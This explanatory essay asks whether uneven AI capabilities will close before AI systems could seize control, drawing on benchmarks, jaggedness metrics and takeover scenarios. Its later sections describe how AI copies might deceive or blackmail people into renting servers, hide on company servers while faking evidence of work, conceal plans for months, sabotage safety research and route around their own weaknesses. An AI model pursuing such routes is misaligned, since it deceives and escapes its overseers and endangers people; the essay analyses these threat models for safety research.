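# Will the gaps in AI capability close before AI systems could take over?

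## The question and the background it needs

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are far better at some tasks than at others that seem just as hard to people. Researchers call such abilities "jagged". This matters for AI safety because some researchers fear that AI systems could one day seize control from people. A system with a serious weakness may be unable to do that, however strong it is elsewhere.

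GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is a good example. Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes*, reported that the model wrote the first Lean proof of a theorem about graded algebras (mathematical systems built up in layers). Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Agata Smoktunowicz, a mathematician at Edinburgh, had proved the theorem on paper in 2006. The model found a new route after the published argument led to a dead end. Bigger claims from the same autumn are harder to assess. OpenAI says that one of its models has settled part of the Yang–Mills problem, a famous open question in mathematical physics, but Hindustan Times, in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), reported that the company was withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists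 decided what to do with it.

In the same month, researchers at Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 very easy questions, such as listing the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when the researchers counted only questions that a model answered correctly and consistently, over repeated tries and small variations of the same question. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Given four tries, all five models reached 100%. They had the ability but fell short on reliability, which means how consistently a system succeeds at something it is able to do.

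Models do better on easy questions in general than on this test, because Kelly and colleagues included only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and where a mistake would look absurd. But the trouble goes beyond pictures and counting. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz found that the same model solves extremely hard problems and often misjudges what the user wanted from it.

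The question is whether weak abilities like these will catch up before AI systems could take over, at that point, or after it. If they catch up before, the first systems able to seize control would be reliable at all kinds of tasks, and people could not count on a silly mistake to expose them. If the last important weakness disappears only at that point, that weakness was holding the systems back, and by then they may be far beyond human level at everything else. Some weak abilities may also catch up only afterwards, since a takeover probably doesn't require reading neon signs. In that case, visible clumsiness would not show that a system is unable to take over. The protective window is the period in which a system has some of the abilities that a takeover needs but lacks at least one.

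### Where the word "jagged" comes from

The image of a jagged frontier comes from an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consulting staff. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues released the study, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, as a working paper in September 2023 and published it in a peer-reviewed journal in March 2026. They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

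One group of tasks concerned a fictional shoe company. The consultants proposed products for a neglected market, segmented the customers and drafted a press release. Those with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and turned in work that graders rated about 32% higher, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). (The working paper had put the quality gain at 40%, and that older number still circulates, for instance in MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*)

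The other task was a brand strategy case, in which the consultants had to reconcile a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given GPT-4 plus the introduction, so the extra guidance seems to have made things worse. GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed a clue in the interviews, and many consultants adopted its wrong conclusion.

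The researchers chose the strategy case because they expected GPT-4 to fail at it, and they had trouble finding a suitable case. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much of a consultant's work was beyond the model's abilities in 2023. It does show that a model can handle some tasks in a job and fail at others, and that experienced professionals may not notice when they move from one kind of task to the other.

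In *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, a post on his newsletter One Useful Thing, co-author Ethan Mollick compared the frontier to a fortress wall that juts out in some places and folds back in others. The model can do the tasks inside the wall, and a task's distance from the centre represents how hard it looks to people. A sonnet and a poem of exactly 50 words seem about equally hard, but GPT-4 wrote good sonnets and kept missing the word count. The wall is invisible, so users learn its shape only by trying tasks.

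Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, applied the word "jagged" to AI systems themselves instead of to the frontier. On 25 July 2024 he posted a note on "Jagged Intelligence", his term for the fact that leading models could solve complex mathematical problems and still fail at very simple ones. His example was a model that had just wrongly answered whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. According to O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, Mollick replied within minutes and pointed to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it before. O'Toole thinks the paper probably inspired the term.

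Karpathy also contrasted language models with people, writing in a passage quoted by The Indian Express that a human brain's knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. Someone who can prove theorems can nearly always compare two decimals, but a language model's success at proving theorems is much weaker evidence that it can do so.

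### How developers make a model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers in stages, starting with pretraining. They split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feed it to the model. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the token that came next would have received a higher probability. Formally, it lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. The model learns whatever patterns help it predict the next token, and nobody writes rules of grammar or arithmetic into it.

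Bhatia (2026) gives a simple example of the process in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*. He set out to teach a small language model the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. He invented a language with 17 symbols: fifteen tiles, the empty square and a full stop. Each "sentence" lists the starting board in 16 symbols, then the tiles to move in sequence, and ends with the full stop when the puzzle is solved. A model trained on such sentences chooses its next move by predicting the next symbol. Large models learn from human writing in the same way, and their habits also come from this process. Mollick, for instance, attributed GPT-4's trouble with 50-word poems to its working in tokens rather than words.

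Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts a problem many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to high scores more likely. The score can come from human raters, or it can be a verifiable reward, a signal that a computer can check automatically, such as whether a program passes its tests or a numerical answer is correct. In a review of 2025 excerpted by Willison (2025), Karpathy named training on verifiable rewards as the year's major new stage. Models trained this way began to break problems into intermediate steps and go back over their own work without being shown how.

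Pretraining covers nearly every subject people write about, but verifiable rewards exist only for some tasks. Researchers disagree a good deal about how much reinforcement learning produces transfer, meaning improvement at tasks outside the training set.

### Agents and time horizons

An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software, whereas a chatbot answers a message and stops. Ordinary software runs the model in a loop. The model writes an action, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next action, until the task is finished or time runs out.

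Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran an agent of this sort in Project Vend. The agent managed a small shop in the company's office, choosing what to stock, setting prices and chatting with customers. In her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner marvelled that it worked at all, then went through its errors. The agent turned down $100 for drinks that cost $15, made up payment addresses, and sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost.

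Small error rates matter more in an agent than in a chatbot because an agent's errors compound over many steps. If each of 20 steps succeeds 97% of the time, and the agent never notices or repairs a mistake, the whole task succeeds only about 54% of the time. Real agents repair some mistakes, so this model is pessimistic, but even the best agents are still far from dependable on everyday tasks. *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, from UA.News, relays results from a test with emails, calendars, receipts and phishing messages. The top model succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half the tasks.

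The usual yardstick for agents is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and record how long skilled people need for each. They then run the model on the tasks and fit a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. One way to write the curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon: at *t* = *h* the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve stands at 0.8, and it works out at *h* × 4^(−1/*β*). With *β* = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two.

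A model with a horizon of eight hours succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours. The model itself may well finish such a task in a few minutes. The horizon is an average over one collection of tasks, so two models with the same horizon can fail at different things.

### Takeover and the all-round machine

In a takeover, AI systems gain decisive control over human affairs against human wishes and keep it. A company replacing its staff with AI agents is not a takeover, and neither is a general using AI to stage a coup, because people are still in charge in both cases. An agent that broke into a computer network and lost control of it a week later would not qualify either. AI systems would need a range of abilities to gain control and keep it while people tried to stop them.

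Older scenarios usually began with a machine that had all of those abilities, so the question of which might be missing rarely came up. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, he reasoned that such a machine would design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, similarly defines its subject as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. But Bostrom allowed for an uneven start, arguing that a system that was very good at improving its own intelligence could use that ability to gain the others.

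The assumption also seemed natural because human skills tend to rise together. It was easy to picture AI moving up a single scale from dull to brilliant, but a system that formalises research mathematics and miscounts the coffee mugs in a photograph has no obvious place on that scale.

### Two expectations

Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that many people she talks to think the gaps are temporary. Some expect "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can do whatever a human employee can do from a laptop. Others expect that once AI can do AI research, it will fix its remaining weaknesses. Her clearest example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). His chart of growth in computing power labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high-schooler.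 The line then continues straight to an automated AI researcher, as if models outgrow their gaps.

Toner suspects the unevenness may continue, though she grants that people who expect it to fade might be right. She also thinks AI could still become better than people at most or all things in the long run. She is interested in the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, put the case for built-in gaps more strongly. *Jagged Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes his remark from the autumn of 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that the problem is "very fundamental". To generalise is to cope with cases that differ from those in training. If Sutskever is right, the gaps come from the way developers now make models, and fixing one weak spot does little to fix others. His remark was about current models, though,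 and leaves open whether a different training method would remove the problem.

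## What it means for a capability gap to close

Sutskever disagrees with people who expect drop-in remote workers about whether the gaps will close, but "close" can mean several things. All of a system's abilities could become about equally strong. Its weakest ability could pass human level, however far ahead the others are. Or every ability needed for a takeover could become strong enough for one, whatever happens to the rest. People can expect one of these and doubt another. Toner, for instance, doubts the first but thinks the second is possible.

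### The drawings by Pueyo and Fraser

In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Mollick discusses two people's differing drawings of where the jagged frontier is going. In Tomas Pueyo's, the AI frontier keeps growing while the human one hardly moves, so the AI's outline eventually encloses the human one but stays jagged. An AI like this could be worse at running a vending machine than at other tasks and still run one better than any person.

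Colin Fraser's two drawings show AI far beyond people in some directions, and far below them or not overlapping with them at all in others. Mollick thinks this could well happen. Current models don't permanently learn from new tasks, and if that problem proves harder to solve than AI companies expect, AI could be superhuman in many areas and still struggle with much of what people do.

Both are sketches that aren't based on data. AI stays uneven in both, so they disagree about whether its weakest abilities will pass human level. Neither shows how strong each ability would need to be for a takeover. The required level would probably be far above human level for some abilities, such as hacking, and well below it for others. Pueyo's AI could therefore surpass humans in every ability and still be unable to take over, while Fraser's might be able to take over even if some of its abilities never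 passed human level.

Automating a task can depend on steps that people find easy. Mollick describes a team that used GPT-4.1 to redo 12 Cochrane reviews, which are thorough summaries of medical evidence. The work took two days instead of about 12 work-years, and the AI was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't email researchers to ask for unpublished data, so a person still had to help, even though missing material of this kind caused less than 1% of the errors.

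### Why the takeover standard decides the question

The table below uses invented numbers to show that each kind of closure can happen without the other two. A score of 100 is the level of an average adult. Suppose that a takeover needs 200 in hacking and 150 in long-term planning, and that reading signs doesn't matter.

| System | Hacking | Planning | Reading signs | Even profile? | Above human level at everything? | Able to take over? |
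|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 | Yes | No | No |
| B | 400 | 120 | 110 | No | Yes | No |
| C | 400 | 160 | 60 | No | No | Yes |

System A is equally mediocre at everything. System B is better than the average person at everything, but it doesn't plan well enough to take over. System C is the only one of the three that could take over, even though it misreads signs that a child could read.

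Capability gaps stop protecting against a takeover when AI becomes good enough at the last ability a takeover needs, so that is the kind of closure that matters here. System C reaches that point even though its abilities are uneven and it doesn't beat people at everything.

The table simplifies by treating the requirement as a fixed score for each ability, when a strength can sometimes make up for a weakness. An AI that was poor at persuading people might pay or blackmail them instead. Several combinations of abilities could therefore be enough for a takeover, and an AI might become capable of one without fixing the weakness that seemed to be holding it back.

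### Measuring unevenness

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a "jaggedness index". They first calculate a model's z-score on each task by subtracting the average human score from the model's score and dividing by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. A z-score of 2 means that the model is two standard deviations above the human average.

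They then clip extreme values at a limit *C*, which is 3 in their example. Anything above 3 becomes 3 and anything below −3 becomes −3:

*z′ᵢ* = max(−*C*, min(*C*, (*xᵢ* − *μᵢ*)/*σᵢ*))

where *xᵢ* is the model's score on task *i*, *μᵢ* is the human average and *σᵢ* is the human standard deviation. The index is the standard deviation of the clipped scores over all *N* tasks:

*J* = √[(1/*N*) Σ (*z′ᵢ* − *z̄′*)²]

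where *z̄′* is the average of the clipped scores. An index of 0 means that the model is equally far above or below people on every task.

Their worked example uses AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

| | AIME 2025 score | z-score | ARC-AGI-1 score | z-score | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | | 64.2% (22.8) | | |
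| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that is (1.99 + 1.02)/2, or about 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro it is (2.29 − 0.47)/2, or 0.91. The newer model improved at both tasks but much more at the puzzles, so the index fell.

Two tasks are too few to show whether Gemini became more even overall, and Morris and colleagues present the numbers only as an illustration. The human baselines also differ, since the mathematics score compares Gemini with people the researchers treat as experts and the puzzle score compares it with people in general. If both scores compared it with ordinary adults, its lead in mathematics would probably look larger, and so would the index.

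A more serious problem is that clipping can hide a gap that matters for takeover. If a model is 3.5 standard deviations above people at one task and 6.0 above them at another, both scores are clipped to 3, so the index is 0. Without clipping, the index would be 1.25. If a takeover needed a score of 5 at both tasks, the model would fall short at the first, but the index would still be 0.

Morris and colleagues clip scores because some tasks are impossible for people, and a few enormous scores could dominate the index. They call the limit "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of human performance, which correspond to z-scores of about 2.3 and 3.1. That would make the limit easier to interpret, but it would still hide differences above it. As models pull ahead of people at more tasks, the index will fall towards zero even if the gaps between the models' abilities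 at different tasks are growing.

The tests also have maximum scores. A model with perfect scores on both would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, and an index of 0.47. For the index to fall to 0, its mathematics score would have to drop to about 11.7 out of 15.

"More even" is ambiguous because it can refer to absolute or relative differences. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge. The model has to guess its way across the spans between them, and long spans are dangerous. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, doubling the number of pylons shortens them to 1 metre and 4 metres. The difference falls from 6 metres to 3, but the long spans are still four times as long as the short ones.

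Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, emphasises that the relative unevenness hasn't changed. People who cross the bridge still spend 80% of the distance on long spans. But the average span they experience has fallen from 6.8 metres to 3.4, so someone who refuses to cross when that figure is above 6 would now cross. The bridge has become good enough for them without becoming more even in Gans's sense. This is a toy example, so it doesn't show how real models improve.

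### Measuring against people

"Human level" is also ambiguous, because people differ. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), also mostly at Google DeepMind, suggest a way to define it more precisely. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI roughly as broadly capable as people. The researchers list ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then calculate what share of the people each system beats.

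A system could fall below the median person in at least one of the ten faculties, beat the median in all ten, or reach the 99th percentile in all ten. Most people would not beat the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. People who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in others, so the true share is higher. Burnell and colleagues illustrated the method with hypothetical systems and didn't score any real ones.

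*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores real models. It defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human intelligence that psychologists built from over a century of research on test results. It adapts human tests to measure these abilities and gives each one up to 10 points.

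| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 averaged 5.7 out of 10 across ten abilities, up from 2.7 for GPT-4, but its weakest ability didn't improve at all. Whether its profile became more even depends on the measure. The standard deviation of the ten scores rose from 2.7 to 3.1 points, so the gaps between abilities grew in absolute terms but shrank relative to the average. The 10-point maximum also hides some unevenness, because a model gets no extra credit for knowing far more than any educated adult.

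Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which means neither could keep new information from recent experience. The tests include remembering the name of someone the user introduced yesterday and applying a formatting rule agreed earlier in the week. Neither model scored any points for linking new pieces of information, remembering the gist of stories, or recalling things exactly.

Developers can partly work around this by putting long documents into the model's input or giving it a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long inputs take a lot of computation, can overload a model's attention, and fail when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

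That is a good reason not to give the model points for human-like memory, but an AI that kept adequate notes could carry out a long takeover plan without such memory. It therefore makes sense to test the whole system, including its tools, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, whereas the index Morris and colleagues describe covers a model without tools.

### How much one weakness should count

A total score can make a crippling weakness look minor. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory and still suffer from a kind of amnesia. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tried to fix this by changing how the ten scores combine. He used a family of averages called generalised means:

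*M*(*p*) = [(1/*n*) Σ *sᵢ*^*p*]^(1/*p*)

where *sᵢ* is the score for ability *i*. When *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average, and a strength can fully make up for a weakness. As *p* falls, weak abilities count for more. When *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, when *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* goes to minus infinity only the weakest ability counts.

Fourati used a version of the profile that gave GPT-5 a total of 58%. GPT-5 scored 16% with the geometric mean, 0% with the harmonic mean, and 24% when averaged over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

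The 16% isn't very meaningful, though. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati's formula replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Using a number a thousand times larger, but still tiny, would have roughly doubled GPT-5's result. He also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on a difficult set of abstract puzzles, but the two scales are unrelated, so the match is weak evidence that the measure is right.

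His approach is still useful for thinking about takeover because it makes explicit how far strengths are assumed to make up for weaknesses. Suppose that GPT-5's memory score rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else improved. The ordinary average would rise only from 58% to 61%, but the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. If the ability to take over depends on these scores more as the geometric mean does, a modest improvement in the weakest ability could matter more than a large gain elsewhere.

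### What has happened to the profile since GPT-5

The scores for GPT-5 are now more than a year old. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so newer models have no official profile to compare with GPT-5's.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He and Hiscott expected ordinary research and engineering to fix most of the weak abilities, but they thought memory storage would need a breakthrough about as big as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. In a later note on the article, Khoja wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in his forecast.

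It's hard to know how much weight to give the memory part of that forecast. *Continual Learning*, a blog post about the same profile, argues that a score of zero gives forecasters no trend to extend. Newer systems seem to learn more within a single session. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, an opinion piece from the consultancy Forrester, says GPT-6 Astra does this, but that "the learning dies with the run".

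A score above 95% also wouldn't guarantee that every gap had closed. Memory storage is worth 10 points, so a model could lose almost half of them and still score above 95%.

A perfect score would also not show that a system could take over. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition leaves out autonomous agency, the ability to pursue goals independently. A system could pass every test and still be bad at running a long operation while people tried to stop it.

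AI could also become dangerous or transformative before all its capability gaps close. Hendrycks and colleagues list several dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can create pandemic pathogens, AI that can attack critical infrastructure, and AI that can keep itself running and defend its existence. Morris and colleagues also think that AI with a few very strong abilities could transform society long before its weakest abilities reach human level.

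### Is unevenness only relative to people?

Perhaps calling an AI's abilities uneven just means that they differ from ours. Nobody finds it strange that a pocket calculator can multiply eight-digit numbers instantly but can't read a sentence. It seems strange that GPT-4 can write good sonnets but gets word counts wrong, because people who can write a sonnet can usually count to 50.

Morris and colleagues largely accept this, calling jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". People are uneven too, but the index uses them as the baseline, so a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as the average person would count as perfectly smooth.

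But researchers can measure unevenness without comparing models with people, as *GENSTRAT* (2026) does with strategy games. It compares a model's strength at each game with the model's average, and scales the difference by how much the payoffs vary when both players move at random. It then uses five features of the games to predict the model's result at each game from its results at the others. The model's unevenness is how far its results differ from those predictions, after allowing for measurement error.

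The researchers checked this by randomly splitting the data for nine models in half and ranking the models on each half. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.57, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, was about twice as uneven as the next most uneven model in both halves. So some of the unevenness seems real, although the measurement is noisy and the result depends on which games and features the researchers chose.

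*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates how much of each ability a test question demands, then works out a model's level from the demands the model can meet. The levels don't depend on which other systems took the test. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes the scales as "absolute". But the 2025 researchers wanted abilities that are meaningful to people, so human judgement still shapes which ones are included.

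The objection therefore partly undermines evenness as a standard, because whether an AI's abilities count as even depends on which abilities you list and how you scale them. The objection matters much less for takeover. If a takeover requires keeping a plan secret for a month, an AI that can't do so will fail, whether or not its abilities count as even.

What a takeover requires still depends partly on people, because they would be trying to stop it. The relevant comparison is with those people and their tools, not with the average adult. An AI could be three standard deviations better than the average adult at hiding its activity on a computer network and still get caught by a professional security team with good AI tools.

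## Which abilities a takeover would require

Any list of the abilities a takeover would require is partly a guess about how well people would defend themselves, and the best-known accounts are based on quite different guesses.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

One chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is about the skills that would matter most to an AI trying to seize control of the world. He calls them superpowers, and *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists six:

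| Superpower | What the AI would use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing money, hardware and infrastructure, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Developing weapons and surveillance |
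| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

Bostrom counts an ability only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, so an AI that could outwit any single security team might still fall short.

But Bostrom thinks the AI wouldn't have to start with all six, because it could use the first to gain the rest. In his scenario, it might do that early on. It then secretly prepares while pretending to cooperate, and acts openly only at the end. A system that was very bad at persuasion but very good at AI research could therefore become persuasive before it tried to take over. This assumes that AI research can fix the other weaknesses, which is uncertain.

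An AI could also use the abilities it has to gain the ones it lacks. In the *Superintelligence 8* discussion, one participant suggested that an AI with superhuman social manipulation could get human researchers to improve it. An AI only as persuasive as a person might manage the same with enough money, which it could earn or steal.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who reviewed Bostrom's book, doubted that more intelligence would bring so much power. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over the physical world. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't rule over them, and he suggested that a supercomputer's relation to people might be similar.

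Bostrom sets a much lower bar for an agent with no opponents. He thinks human-level intelligence, or strength in just a few narrow areas, would be enough for a patient and well-coordinated agent to spread through much of the accessible universe. If he's right, most of the abilities a takeover requires are needed to overcome opposition, and an AI that had already won could get by despite many of its weaknesses. But it would still have to keep power stations and chip factories running.

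### Hundreds of millions of human-level copies

Holden Karnofsky thinks that AI could defeat humanity without any superpowers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines an AI that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers used to train it could then run many copies. Drawing on a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimates that they could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run themselves.

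Karnofsky accepts that a takeover would be harder because people could switch the servers off, but he thinks the AI copies could find somewhere safe to run. They might persuade, deceive or blackmail people into renting buildings and servers for them. Such a headquarters would officially belong to a human, so the authorities might not notice it. The copies could also hide on a company's own servers and fake evidence that they were doing their jobs.

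Karnofsky's scenario requires less brilliance than Bostrom's, but it still assumes an AI that can do more or less every intellectual task a person can, and so has no large gaps. Large numbers of copies can make up for a lack of genius, but they help much less with an ability that every copy lacks. Copies of a system with gaps would all have the same ones. If one copy regularly misjudges what people want, 100 million copies probably will too.

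### Greenblatt's levels

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ranks AI systems by how much they speed up the people who build AI. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, a "3x AI" is as useful to an AI company as having its employees work three times faster. He puts AI that dominates top human experts at the upper end. Such AI beats them at virtually every task that someone can do remotely, works at least twice as fast, and costs no more than five times as much.

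Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* adds rough guesses about risk. The table expresses the risk from AI at each capability level as an equally bad chance of AI takeover, assuming the company makes no special effort to deal with hidden misalignment (AI systems secretly working against their developers).

| Level | What the AI is like | Equivalent chance of takeover |
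|---|---|---|
| 3x AI | About as smart as a junior engineer, but extremely knowledgeable; sometimes does "really stupid things" | 0.25% |
| 10x AI | About as smart as a median engineer at a top AI company, but somewhat less robust than a person | 5% |
| Full automation of AI research | People no longer add substantial value | 25% |
| Dominates top human experts | Better than the best people at virtually all remote work | No figure |
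| Very generally superhuman | Far better than people at virtually all cognitive tasks | No figure |

Greenblatt left full automation of AI research out of his original levels and later wrote that he wished he had included it. He thinks it probably requires less than dominating top experts, which may mean fixing every weakness relative to people, including in vision. His guesses imply that the risk could already be very large while AI systems still had visible gaps.

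He calls the numbers very uncertain, and they aren't the odds that an AI at each level would win an open fight with humanity. An AI could also do damage by quietly sabotaging safety research. Redwood Research points out that even an AI that easily escaped a reckless company would still have to out-compete humans for control of the world, which would be hard.

### One chain or several routes

Whether a single gap would stop a takeover depends on how the abilities combine. Suppose that a takeover needs ten abilities, and that there's a 95% chance that an AI is good enough at each one. If those chances are independent, the chance that it's good enough at all ten is

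0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

If the chance for one of the ten is only 10%, the result falls to

0.95⁹ × 0.10 ≈ 6%.

Making the AI perfect at the other nine would only raise this to 10%.

Now suppose that there are three separate ways to take over, each needing three abilities of its own, and that the AI has a 50% chance of being good enough at each ability. Any one route is open with a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5%. The chance that at least one is open is

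1 − (1 − 0.125)³ ≈ 33%.

If one of the nine abilities drops to 10%, it spoils only its own route, and the total falls from 33% to about 25%.

However, the routes might all require the same ability, such as hiding plans for months. Each route might also require two other abilities, each of which the AI has a 50% chance of having. In that case, the chance that the AI has all the abilities for at least one route is 29% if it has a 50% chance of being able to hide its plans, and about 6% if that chance is 10%.

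| What a takeover needs | Starting chance | Chance if one ability falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All of ten abilities, each at 95% | 60% | 6% |
| Any of three separate routes, each with three abilities at 50% | 33% | 25% |
| Any of three routes that all depend on one ability, everything at 50% | 29% | 6% (if the common ability falls) |

So having many routes to takeover helps an AI system little if the same weakness affects them all. The numbers are invented, but they show why it matters which abilities have substitutes.

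The independence assumption is doubtful because the same training often improves several abilities at once, which makes them more likely to be good enough together. In the first example, the 60% would rise to 95% if the ten abilities always succeeded or failed together, and fall to 50% if no two ever fell short at the same time. But if one ability has only a 10% chance of being good enough, the total can't exceed 10%, however the abilities are related.

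Correlation between separate routes has the opposite effect. If the three routes were always open or closed together, the chance that at least one was open would be 12.5% instead of 33%. People's reactions could also lower the chance. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried that an AI that could only trade shares might do it well enough to gather a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would close its stock markets before it let a single trader become that dominant.

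How much repeated attempts would help depends on what the 6% in the first example represents. If it represents luck that varies between attempts, ten independent attempts would have a 48% chance of at least one success. If it represents doubt about whether the AI has the ability, the chance would stay at 6% however many times it tried. A failed attempt would also warn people, so later ones would probably be harder.

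### Ways around a missing ability

Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, gives a simple model of how to work around a weakness. He treats a job as a chain of tasks and multiplies the success rates, as in the first example above. If it's cheap to split the job up, each task can go to whichever of the AI and the human is better at it. The result is then

∏ max(*qᵢ*ᴴ, *qᵢ*ᴬᴵ)

where *qᵢ*ᴴ and *qᵢ*ᴬᴵ are the human's and the AI's success rates on task *i*. If the AI with nine strong abilities and one at 10% gave the weak task to a person who succeeds 80% of the time, its overall chance would rise from about 6% to 50%.

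Coey is writing about businesses, where people are usually willing to help and nobody has to keep the project secret. His model also has conditions that an AI attempting a takeover might not meet. The AI would have to know which tasks it was bad at, and those tasks would have to be separable from the rest. A tendency to misread people, for instance, might affect almost every task a little, so the AI would have no separate set of tasks to hand over.

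An AI might instead choose a plan that avoids its weak spots. Coey expects companies to design new sequences of tasks in which AI is good at every step, and an AI planning a takeover could do the same.

Software tools and other AI models can fill some gaps. An AI that misreads photographs could pass them to a specialised vision program. Copies of the same AI can check each other's work. If each copy misses an error half the time, and the misses are independent, five copies will all miss it only about 3% of the time. But copies have the same training, so they will often miss the same errors. A different model may catch them, although it might also alert its developers or refuse to help.

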